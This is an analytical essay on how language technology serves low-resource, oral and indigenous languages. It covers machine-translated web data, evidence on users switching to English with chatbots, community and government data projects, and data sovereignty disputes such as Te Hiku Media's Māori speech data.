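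Bird also thinks it is a mistake to rank all languages by how much data they have, because people use them for different purposes. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) divides them into standardised languages, local languages and contact languages, which people use to deal with outsiders. *Must NLP be Extractive?* (Bird, 2024) counts about 500 languages that are supported by institutions such as schools, and about 6,500 others that are mainly oral. Their speakers ask an elder when they want to know something, and use a contact language with the outside world. Bird therefore wants companies to build translation and speech recognition for contact languages, including regional kinds of English that software handles badly.

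For the oral languages, Bird proposes something much more local. In Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia, he walked the same route past 18 places with eight residents, who explained each place in Kunwinjku. The recordings total an hour and 41 minutes. They stay in the community and make full sense only to someone standing in the right place, so newcomers still have to ask the residents for help. People were eager to take part, and many liked not having to write, because a new standard spelling had made them afraid of getting it wrong.

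If Bird is right, people rarely use translation software for oral languages and use it much more for contact languages. Nobody seems to have compared the two. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a system that translates 1,600 languages, counting a language twice if the system supports it in two scripts. Many of these must still be languages that Bird considers oral. Figures on how many of their speakers use the system would be a good test of his argument.

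Held and colleagues, citing Bird, write that many communities do not want digital archives or technology for their languages, especially under outside control. Neither they nor Bird estimates how many. Bird cites an Australian survey in which most people cared more about connection to their culture than about becoming fluent in their ancestral language. This is a reason to doubt that they need a translation app, but it does not show that they would refuse one. Bird's own experience comes mostly from one small region, and he says that no community is unanimous.

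Some speakers want the technology. According to *Diversity and Language Technology* (2023), many Swahili speakers consider digital representation an urgent project. On the website of the consultancy Africa Practice, a Shilluk writer complains that Anthropic's Claude produced only a few short paragraphs when asked about the history of the Shilluk, one of South Sudan's largest peoples.

People who want tools in their own language can also want better English. Bird's main language teacher in Kabulwarnamyo, Stuart Guymala, asked him to repeat the tour in standard Australian English so that Guymala could give it to visitors that way. He would otherwise have used Aboriginal English, which has less prestige.

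Bird's plan to concentrate on contact languages also has drawbacks. Better recognition of Aboriginal English would not help an elder who speaks little English to talk to a doctor, and it would give younger people another reason to use English. Bird replies that people need distinct uses for a threatened language. If an app only does what they already do in the dominant language, they will easily go back to that language. He thinks researchers should start from what a community has already decided to do, and that giving up on indigenous languages would be counterproductive.

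### Concepts that translation loses

*Diversity and Language Technology*, by Paula Helm, Gábor Bella and colleagues, looks at the effects on people who do use the technology. It argues that language systems have a built-in bias towards the languages of powerful groups, and so represent those groups' concepts better than other people's. The paper calls the result epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. This can mean giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice (testimonial injustice), or that people lack shared concepts for understanding and explaining their own experience (hermeneutical injustice).

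Word databases built around English can lose distinctions that other languages make. Swahili distinguishes uncooked rice (*mchele*) from cooked rice (*wali*), and Japanese does the same with *kome* and *gohan*, but English uses "rice" for both. *Layers of technology in pluriversal design* (Koch, Bella and colleagues, 2024) explains that early multilingual word databases started from a network of English concepts, to which developers attached the words of other languages. This made English the "hub language". If the network has only one concept for rice as food, all four words attach to it, and a program that translates *gohan* into Swahili through the network has no way to choose between *wali* and *mchele*.

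Indian researchers later built a database with Hindi as the hub, and others combined the Hindi and English concepts. That helps Hindi speakers, but a smaller Indian language could lose its own distinctions in a Hindi network as easily as in an English one.

Modern language models do not depend on such a network. They learn words from context, so a model trained on enough Swahili recipes would learn that people eat *wali*. The argument therefore supports a narrower prediction, that models should do worst where a language has little text and makes distinctions that English lacks. The grammar tests by Burkert and colleagues give some support to this prediction, since most models could not reliably judge sentences that depended on rules absent from English. The evidence on vocabulary is mostly individual examples.

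Bird gives one of the best examples. He once invited Guymala, a ranger, to do "language work", using the Kunwinjku word *durkmiri* for "work". The other rangers burst out laughing. *Durkmiri* is ceremonial labour that honours ancestors. People also use it for physical labour, but not for sitting with a notebook and drinking tea. A dictionary that translates it as "work" is not exactly wrong, but Bird could not have learned from that translation that the word didn't fit what he was proposing.

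However, Bird can explain the word in a few English sentences, and a language model could do the same if it had learned that explanation. A language can express a concept even if it has no single word for it. The loss is more serious when the people affected cannot see it. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* gives the example of asylum seekers whose cases depend on machine translation. Applicants who know only their own language cannot check the translation of their account.

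*Invisible Languages* also calls it testimonial injustice when a model handles Swahili worse than English. This stretches Fricker's term, because a program trained on too little Swahili has no prejudice against the speaker. A case much closer to what Fricker meant is when an official reads the program's bad translation and concludes that the applicant is unreliable.

### Missionaries, language codes and religious texts

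In *The colonial roots and continuities of AI language culture*, Schneider and Migge argue that technologists' idea that the world divides neatly into languages comes partly from missionaries. In many places people used several ways of speaking, depending on their rank, religion or occupation. A missionary who wanted to translate the Bible had to pick one, write it down and give it rules. Officials and later linguists then treated it as the language of that territory and its people. According to Global Bible's *Language and the Missionary World Map* (2024), Bible translation produced a linguistic map of the world. Brunner (2026) notes that a missionary grammar is often the first description of a language, and sometimes still the only one.

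The Summer Institute of Linguistics (SIL) directly links Bible translation to present-day software. Founded in the United States in 1934, it trains Bible translators and publishes the language catalogue Ethnologue. The International Organization for Standardization invited SIL to develop ISO 639-3, a set of three-letter codes for all languages, and then put it in charge of assigning the codes. Developers use them to label their data. Smart and colleagues quote a remark that what counts as a language "is about who has a three-letter code".

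Schneider and Migge acknowledge large differences between the two periods. AI has no equivalent of slavery, and technology companies describe linguistic diversity as wealth instead of ranking peoples by their grammar. But they see the old ranking continuing, now based on the amount of data instead of the supposed level of civilisation, along with the old missionary promise of "help". Their main example is Meta's translation project, *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which Migge's *Continuities between European Colonialism and the AI Industry* (2026) also examines. To choose its 200 languages, Meta began with those that had a Wikipedia edition, added others that speakers suggested, and asked linguists which ones had a standard written form.

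The history is sound, and developers admit that the codes fit badly. *Omnilingual MT* calls its use of them arbitrary and says that they do not always match speakers' own ideas of their languages. But the same problem occurs in countries that no overseas power colonised. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) includes many dialects of German, Swedish and Danish that have no code of their own, and found Low Saxon texts that could belong under more than one code. It uses the codes anyway, because other researchers know them and have labelled their collections with them. A spell-checker also has to treat some spellings as correct, so developers cannot avoid drawing boundaries between varieties. If they divided languages more finely, each variety would have even less text.

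Missionaries have had a more measurable effect on what the text is about. They gave Mizo, a language of north-east India, its Latin alphabet in the late nineteenth century. For decades people used written Mizo mainly for Bible translation, according to *Towards English - Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (2026). Most of the Mizo text available online is therefore religious, and little of it is technical or administrative. A system trained on it will handle religious text far better than legal text.

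The many Bible pages in FineWeb2 show that Mizo is not unusual. Held and colleagues argue that a dataset can cover many languages and still carry a colonial outlook if its text comes from the churches that accompanied colonial rule. This describes the text fairly, but many of these communities have been Christian for generations and now regard the Bible as their own. Some Bible translators have a similar worry about AI. The Wycliffe Global Alliance warns that missions could replicate colonial hierarchies if they use it uncritically.

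### The dispute over "low-resource"

Critics object to the term "low-resource" because it makes a shortage of data sound like a defect of the language. CASTAC, an anthropology blog, argues that the term hides the political history behind the shortage. *Invisible Languages* cites the same objection from Adebara and Abdul-Mageed, two researchers on African languages, and prefers "systematically under-resourced", which puts responsibility on institutions that chose not to invest in dictionaries and datasets.

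In Meta's project, a language was low-resource if it had fewer than a million publicly available sentence pairs with any other language in the set. Māori, Burmese and Odia were low-resource, but so were Occitan, a regional language of southern France, and both written standards of Norwegian. Norway has been independent since 1905 and is one of the world's richest countries. Nepali was also low-resource, although Britain never ruled Nepal.

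The label "low-resource" therefore does not single out colonised languages. Schneider and Migge say that low-resource languages typically have colonial histories, but that the group also includes other minority languages. The term is useful as a measure of data if the writer says what was counted, but misleading when people treat it as an explanation. The term "under-resourced" implies an explanation before anyone has checked whether it holds for the language in question.

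### Naming the language in a study

Researchers often don't name the language they study when it is English. They used to call a method "language-agnostic" even if they had tested it only on English. The computational linguist Emily Bender objected to this practice in 2011, and her advice that researchers should always name the language they study became known as the Bender Rule. She argued that an unnamed language is usually English, and that readers may then assume the result holds for every language.

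Some web page filters limit word and line length, but their designers did not describe these limits as rules for English. If they had, later developers might have tested the limits before applying them to Chinese or Amharic.

The rule also affects counts of the languages the field studies. Held and colleagues searched their 58,000 papers for language names and found that over 60 percent of the research dealt with Western European languages. They used a language model to discard accidental matches, such as a citation of an author called Serrano, which is also the name of a Californian language. Papers that study English without saying so are missing from the English count, so the true share of English is probably higher.

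They also asked whether attention was spreading to more languages. One common measure of diversity is the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is a language's share of the mentions. It rises as more languages appear, even if one of them still dominates. Dividing it by its highest possible value, ln n for n languages, gives the equitability, which is 1 when all languages get equal attention.

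Suppose that in one year English gets 70 percent of mentions and three other languages get 10 percent each. The entropy is 0.94 and the equitability 0.68. If English later still gets 70 percent but fifteen other languages share the rest equally, the entropy rises to 1.42 and the equitability falls to 0.51. Something similar seems to have happened in the field. Held and colleagues found that since the first proceedings of its main conference, diversity had increased but equitability had not risen significantly.

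Naming the language a paper studies takes one word, and it is hard to think of a good argument against it. But this cannot make research more equal by itself, because a paper with "English" in its title is still about English. A study can also name many languages and remain largely about the West. Held and colleagues examined XQuAD, a reading test that researchers translated from English into other languages. They found that 24 of its 47 Wikipedia articles are mainly about North America or Europe, and one is about Africa.

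### What the word "colonial" adds

All of these arguments face the objection that "colonial" assigns blame without explaining anything. English is not the only language that displaces others. French pushed Breton and Occitan out of schools in France itself, Spanish replaced Quechua in most formal writing in the Andes, and Hindi and Mandarin have taken over many uses of smaller languages in India and China. Language models also neglect varieties in rich countries. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) describes this problem for the dialect of Mainz, a German city. In all these places, a state or its schools chose one standard language, and most writing came to be in that language. Governments can do this without colonies, though colonial governments often did it with much more violence.

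Scholars can reply that some of these cases are also colonial. Held and colleagues describe Black Americans as subject to "internal colonialism", which involves forced entry into a society, the destruction or transformation of a people's values, rule by others and racism. This definition does not fit the people of Mainz, so it does distinguish colonial cases from others. It also helps to explain a harm that several studies found, in which software wrongly classified posts in African American English as hate speech more often than other posts. American slaveholders barred enslaved people from writing, and schools and the media later excluded African American English, which left few texts for training.

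But research money explains differences in how much attention languages receive better than colonial history does. Held and colleagues note that researchers have paid much more attention to African American English than to Jamaican Patois, Haitian Creole or Australian Aboriginal English. All four have histories of slavery or colonial rule. The main difference is that speakers of African American English live in the country that publishes the most research. Strategic interest has had a similar effect. Work on languages of the Soviet Union grew between 1960 and 1980, and work on Middle Eastern languages grew between 2000 and 2010, both during conflicts with the United States.

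Colonial history has a stronger bearing on who should control the data. Australian authorities punished Aboriginal children for speaking their languages. When Māori activists in New Zealand refused to let global companies collect recordings of their language, they said the data would go to "the very same people that beat that language out of our mouths", who would sell it back to them. An American company in 2022 did not run the colonial schools that punished Māori children, but people who lost much of a language by force have a good reason to want control over what remains. That reason would hold even if poverty explained the whole shortage of data.

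Refusal can leave a language without speech recognition, however, because nobody can build it without recordings. A young speaker who wants to dictate a message will then do it in English. Māori speakers partly avoided this problem because they had organisations that could collect data and build tools themselves. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022), for example, describes a project that sought the community's feedback at every step. A people with a few thousand speakers and no programmers may have to choose between accepting a company's terms and having no tools.

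## What is widening and what is narrowing the gap

Text in a small language does not have to come from its speakers. Since the late 1990s, website owners have been able to translate their pages by machine, and a publisher funded by advertising may post the same article in thirty languages that nobody on its staff can read. Crawlers collect these pages, developers train models on them, and the models learn the mistakes of older translation software. People then use the models to translate more pages. As this repeats, a language could gain text every year while the average quality of that text falls.

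### Machine-translated pages in training data

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, started with a collection of sentence pairs that software had matched across 90 languages in Common Crawl archives from 2017 to 2020. If the collection paired an English sentence with a Spanish one and with a Portuguese one, they joined all three into a group. This produced 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion sentences. They compared sentences that existed in two languages with those that existed in many.

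| Languages in the group | Share of all grouped sentences (%) | Translation quality (score) | Length of the English sentence (characters) | Conversation and opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9 | 74.5 | 104 | 22.5 |
| 3–4 | 29.7 | 72.7 | 86 | 29.9 |
| 5–7 | 15.7 | 70.4 | 71 | 33.3 |
| 8 or more | 11.7 | 68.3 | 60 | 40.1 |

Translations were worse for sentences that existed in more languages, which suggests machine translation. In the ten languages with the least text, the average translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Most translated text in those smaller languages is therefore probably machine translation.

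Thompson and colleagues also looked up 100 sentences from the largest groups that linguists had classified as conversation or opinion. Most came from low-quality articles that seemed to have been written in English first, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. A language can gain many such pages that contain nothing about the places where people speak it.

The study found that 57 percent of the grouped sentences existed in at least three languages, which some news reports took to mean that machines had translated 57 percent of the web. Only 9.4 percent of all English sentences in the archives had any translation at all. The researchers could calculate the share of sentences with a translation only for the 54 languages with the most text, and they scored quality only for translations between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Their conclusion that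 machine translation makes up a large part of the whole web in smaller languages is plausible but inferred. The matching software was also biased towards machine translations over human ones, which may have inflated the result.

The risk is greatest for languages in which people have written the least. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that Māori made up 0.0014 percent of Common Crawl's archive in September 2025, which is about 35,000 pages in a crawl of 2.5 billion. A travel company that published 35,000 machine-translated pages in Māori and as many in English would double the amount of Māori but increase English by only about 0.003 percent.

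Developers could discard sentences that exist in many languages, as Thompson and colleagues suggest. But religious text is also more common among these sentences, and much of it may come from the Bible, which people have translated into more languages than almost any other book. In a language whose clean text is mostly biblical, such a filter could remove the best text along with the worst. Translation software has improved greatly since 2020, so newly translated pages should contain fewer errors, but the old ones often stay online.

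### Wikipedia in small languages

Bad translations on Wikipedia can do more damage than those on a hotel's website, because developers often use Wikipedia to set their quality filters. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the Inuktitut edition and found machine-translated passages in more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences. Nearly all the articles in the Greenlandic edition were written by people who did not speak Greenlandic. Kenneth Wehr, who managed that edition, deleted most of them and eventually asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. These figures are rough estimates, and nobody seems to have measured how much such articles have harmed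 a particular model.

Greenlandic speakers have also gained from the technology. Polar Journal describes ChatGPT's Greenlandic translations as impressive. Earlier online tools translated only between Greenlandic and Danish, and did it badly. A Greenlandic speaker who asks for a translation can spot and fix errors, but when someone who cannot read the language publishes a faulty translation in an encyclopedia, the errors may stay there until a crawler collects them.

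OBDILCI, which counts every language version of a website, welcomes the growth of translation and believes that the web is rapidly becoming more multilingual with the help of AI tools. Its figures do not yet show how fast. The share of popular sites that were multilingual rose from 34 percent in April 2026 to 37 percent in June, but its staff changed the program between the two counts. Only about 1 percent of the sites used an embedded Google Translate tool, so most of the other language versions are probably pages that the sites publish themselves, which crawlers can collect. The translations that OBDILCI welcomes may therefore include many that Thompson and colleagues would want to keep out of training data, even though a clumsy translation still helps a Thai customer who could not otherwise read a returns policy.

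### Whether AI moves people towards English

If AI works best in English, people may start using English in place of other languages. Surangika Ranathunga, a computer scientist from Sri Lanka, predicts this in Massey University's *AI speaks English*, and warns that languages with poor AI support could decline as a result. People do use a lot of English with chatbots, but it is much harder to show that they do so because AI works better in English.

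The broadest evidence comes from *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), a study of 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally lower than the estimated share of the population who knew English, but in Africa and Asia it was often higher. Languages in which models scored below about 65 percent on a standard test were used less than a hundredth as much as English. Above that level, use rose with the score. African languages averaged 41 percent on the test and hardly appeared in the conversations.

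Daepp and Slaughter do not claim that poor quality caused people to use English. Regular chatbot users in 2024 were probably more educated than the general population, and in much of Africa secondary school is taught in English. A Ugandan graduate may type a question in English because of their schooling. Comparing users with the whole population cannot show whether they used English for this reason or because of poor quality.

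*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) asked 42 university students, mostly from the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba, which language they preferred in different situations. Many people on the islands use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, called Papiamentu or Papiamento. Most of the students preferred the creole with family (74 percent) and friends (83 percent), and Dutch at university (60 percent). With AI, 67 percent preferred English, which was not the top choice in any other situation. Colonial schooling is unlikely to explain this preference, because the islands were Dutch colonies and their secondary schools still teach in Dutch.

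The students also held two short conversations with a chatbot. The average share of messages in the creole or Spanish rose from 15 percent when they discussed university to 24 percent when they discussed local food and culture, although the increase was not statistically significant across the whole group. English was the most common language in both conversations, perhaps partly because the chatbot had opened in English. Bush and colleagues did not ask why the students preferred English with AI. The students may have expected better answers in English, or they may have been used to English on screens.

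*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) covers 202,590 conversations, the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in four countries. The table shows how often people used the leading language when they asked ChatGPT to do a task, such as drafting a CV, and when they mainly shared feelings or reflections.

| Country | Leading language | Tasks (%) | Personal expression (%) |
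|---|---|---|---|
| India | English | 88.6 | 68.7 |
| Nigeria | English | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Pakistan | English | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 85.2 | 76.3 |

Most of the difference between the two columns comes from the subject of the conversation. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared conversations on the same topic, the typical gap was under one percentage point. This suggests that people chose English mainly for subjects they already handled in English, such as job applications. Portuguese is the first language of nearly all Brazilians. Few people in the other three countries grew up with English as their only language, yet participants there used English for tasks at least as much as Brazilians used Portuguese. That fits the influence of British colonial schooling better than that of AI. But the participants did paid work on an online platform, so they probably knew more English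 than most of their compatriots. The language detector also often mislabels Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters.

Use of other languages is also growing. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share since July 2023. All three are far from the best-supported languages, so any pull towards English has not stopped their speakers from using them.

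Others may respond to poor support by not using AI at all. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), a Microsoft study of 147 countries and economies, found that AI use per person was less than half as high in countries where low-resource languages predominate. After controlling for income, electricity, internet access and age, it estimated that the share of people using AI was still about 20 percent lower.

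*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions and found them half as accurate in African languages as in English. The models' confidence was also less useful in the African languages for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence 82 percent of the time in English but only 60 percent in the African languages, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

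Young people were moving to English online for other reasons too. The BBC's *Young people using English over Welsh on social media* reports on a survey of about 1,600 young people in Wales, which found that a large majority of Welsh-speaking children used mainly English on social media, even with other Welsh speakers. Platforms let them write Welsh as easily as English, so the habit must have another cause, such as writing to groups of friends who don't all speak Welsh.

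Daepp and Slaughter suggest a better test. When a company releases a model that is much better in Burmese but only slightly better in English, researchers could check whether people in Myanmar start writing more Burmese within a few weeks. Schools cannot change that quickly, so a sudden shift would be strong evidence that a model's quality in a language affects whether people choose to write in it.

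### Adding pages, recordings and models

Projects that try to narrow the gap address different obstacles between a speaker and a finished model. The earliest is the lack of support in mainstream devices and software, which Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* estimates affects over 6,000 languages. Speakers of these languages can hardly produce the text needed to train a model.

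Where people do publish online, a crawler still has to find their pages. Common Crawl's Web Languages Project asks speakers to submit addresses for the crawler to use as starting points. Vaughan reports that by September 2025, 67 people had made 266 contributions and supplied over 4,700 addresses. If each address led to 100 new pages in small languages, the total would be 470,000, a tiny share of an archive of billions of pages but more than ten times the number of Māori pages. The actual effect is unclear because Vaughan does not compare the archive before and after. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) says that Common Crawl is continuing to work on under-represented languages, but gives no figures.

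Finding existing web pages helps little in languages that have few of them, so other projects pay or persuade people to produce new data. Masakhane, a network of African researchers that began in 2019, labelled the names of people, places and organisations in news text in 20 African languages. When the team trained models on one language and tested them on another, choosing the best training language gave scores 14 points higher on average than defaulting to English.

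Speech can be recorded even where a language has no settled spelling or few of its speakers can read and write. African Next Voices, which the Gates Foundation funds, had recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa by 2025. Google's Project Vaani is collecting more than 150,000 hours from every district of India to capture dialects as well as languages, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026).

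India has gone furthest in turning such data into public tools. In 2023, AI4Bharat, a research laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, released a free translation system for all 22 of the country's constitutionally recognised languages, along with 230 million sentence pairs. The system did better than earlier ones on several tests. Bhashini, a government programme, gives developers and public services access to translation and speech software from AI4Bharat and others. In Sri Lanka, Ranathunga's team spent three years preparing a collection of more than 100,000 parallel sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Meta called a language low-resource if it had fewer than about ten times that number, but the Sri Lankan government is considering building its own translation systems on the team's work.

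Public money also pays for whole models. AI Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asia, on a mixture with 13 percent Southeast Asian text, compared with about 0.5 percent in Llama 2. For later versions it adapted models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, which saved a lot of computing but left it dependent on foreign companies' tokenizers and choices of data. The Swiss universities behind Apertus trained their model from scratch on a public supercomputer and published the method, so others can check or change the mix of languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus rivalled or beat other downloadable models on multilingual tests. Apertus also covers Romansh, a Swiss national language that accounts for only 0.0011 percent of the pages in Common Crawl.

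The large companies still support the most languages. Google added 110 to its translation service in June 2024, about a quarter of them African. In November 2025 Meta released speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages. In 78 percent of them, the software made fewer than ten errors per hundred characters on Meta's tests. That is accurate enough for searching a recording, but ten errors per hundred characters can leave many of the words in a sentence wrong. Adding a language takes much less work than making the software reliable in it, as Facebook's experience with Burmese showed.

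A few projects need hardly any data. In WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts*, Jared Coleman, a computer scientist and member of the Big Pine Paiute Tribe in California, describes a translation tool he built with two colleagues. A language model breaks an English sentence into simple ones, and a program with hand-written grammar rules translates those into Paiute, so the model needs to handle only English. The translations can be stiff and lose detail, but someone who knows Paiute can correct a rule directly, which nobody can do with a parameter in a large model.

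Governments can also create demand. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language*, the Welsh Language Commissioner expects organisations that use AI in public services to test it in Welsh, and does not accept new technology as an excuse for neglecting their legal duties to the language. This gives suppliers that want contracts in Wales a reason to make their software work in Welsh, even though nearly every Welsh speaker also knows English. Few languages have a regulator with such powers.

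### The commitment to reach 3.4 billion people

In September 2026, 60 organisations announced a goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages today's AI models serve poorly to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane, AI4Bharat, Bhashini and AI Singapore. Meta, which has built translation and speech systems for more languages than most of the signatories, is not on the list.

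The partners plan to build openly licensed data, tests of progress, and models and applications that anyone can use. ABC News reports that a secretariat will track each partner's promises, but the governance was still unsettled at the launch. The announcement does not set a minimum quality, so it was unclear whether a chatbot that answers half of its questions correctly in Hausa would count. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic admitted that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

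The goal is measured in people, which favours large languages. Ethnologue's figures put only about a billion people outside the 200 largest languages, so at least 2.4 billion of the 3.4 billion must speak one of those 200. The partners could therefore meet 70 percent of the goal without supporting any other language. Starting with Bengali, Hausa and Javanese is a sensible way to help the most people, but it would do little for Guarani or Inuktitut. Progress reports would show this only if they counted languages as well as people.

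### Data sovereignty and scale

The partners also promise to respect data sovereignty, a community's right to decide how others collect and use data about it, including recordings and texts in its language. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, which gives the full text of the commitment, calls for consent and for non-proprietary data to be "open to every builder". These aims can conflict, because a community that releases recordings under an open licence cannot easily stop a particular company from using them.

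Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, kept control of its speech data. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori phrases aloud, and more than 2,500 contributed over 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition that now transcribes Māori with about 92 percent accuracy. Its licence, based on *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), lets others use the data only for purposes that benefit Māori. The broadcaster can offer transcription to anyone without giving away the recordings.

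However, such a licence covers only the data the community holds. OpenAI trained its speech-recognition program Whisper on audio from the web, including more than 1,300 hours labelled as Māori. That is over four times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign, though some of the audio may be mislabelled, since detectors often confuse small languages. Te Hiku objected to the lack of consent, but the model was already public.

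*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026), a review from Hong Kong Baptist University, examines projects for Māori, Irish, Guaraní and Inuktitut, some run by governments and some with large technology companies. It argues that a project can revive a language ethically only if the community has real power over it. The four languages differ greatly in who could exercise that power.

Irish is an official language of Ireland and the European Union, so public institutions steadily produce translations that they can publish without asking anyone to share private recordings. Inuktitut has a similar but smaller supply. The legislature of Nunavut, a Canadian territory where most people are Inuit, publishes its debates in Inuktitut and English, and researchers have matched 1.3 million sentence pairs from them. Microsoft worked with the territory's government to add Inuktitut to its translator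 in 2021. An elected government could agree to this on behalf of its citizens far more easily than it could agree to release recordings of their grandparents. Guaraní has millions of speakers in Paraguay and others in neighbouring countries, and no single body could consent for all of them.

Asking permission also takes time that a developer of a model for 1,600 languages may not want to spend. Each community that withholds its data may make the model slightly worse for speakers of related languages, because of cross-lingual transfer. The Mozilla Data Collective, another signatory, offers a compromise by letting communities share datasets on their own terms. They can then refuse some uses and charge for others, provided that developers cannot get similar text or speech from the open web for free.
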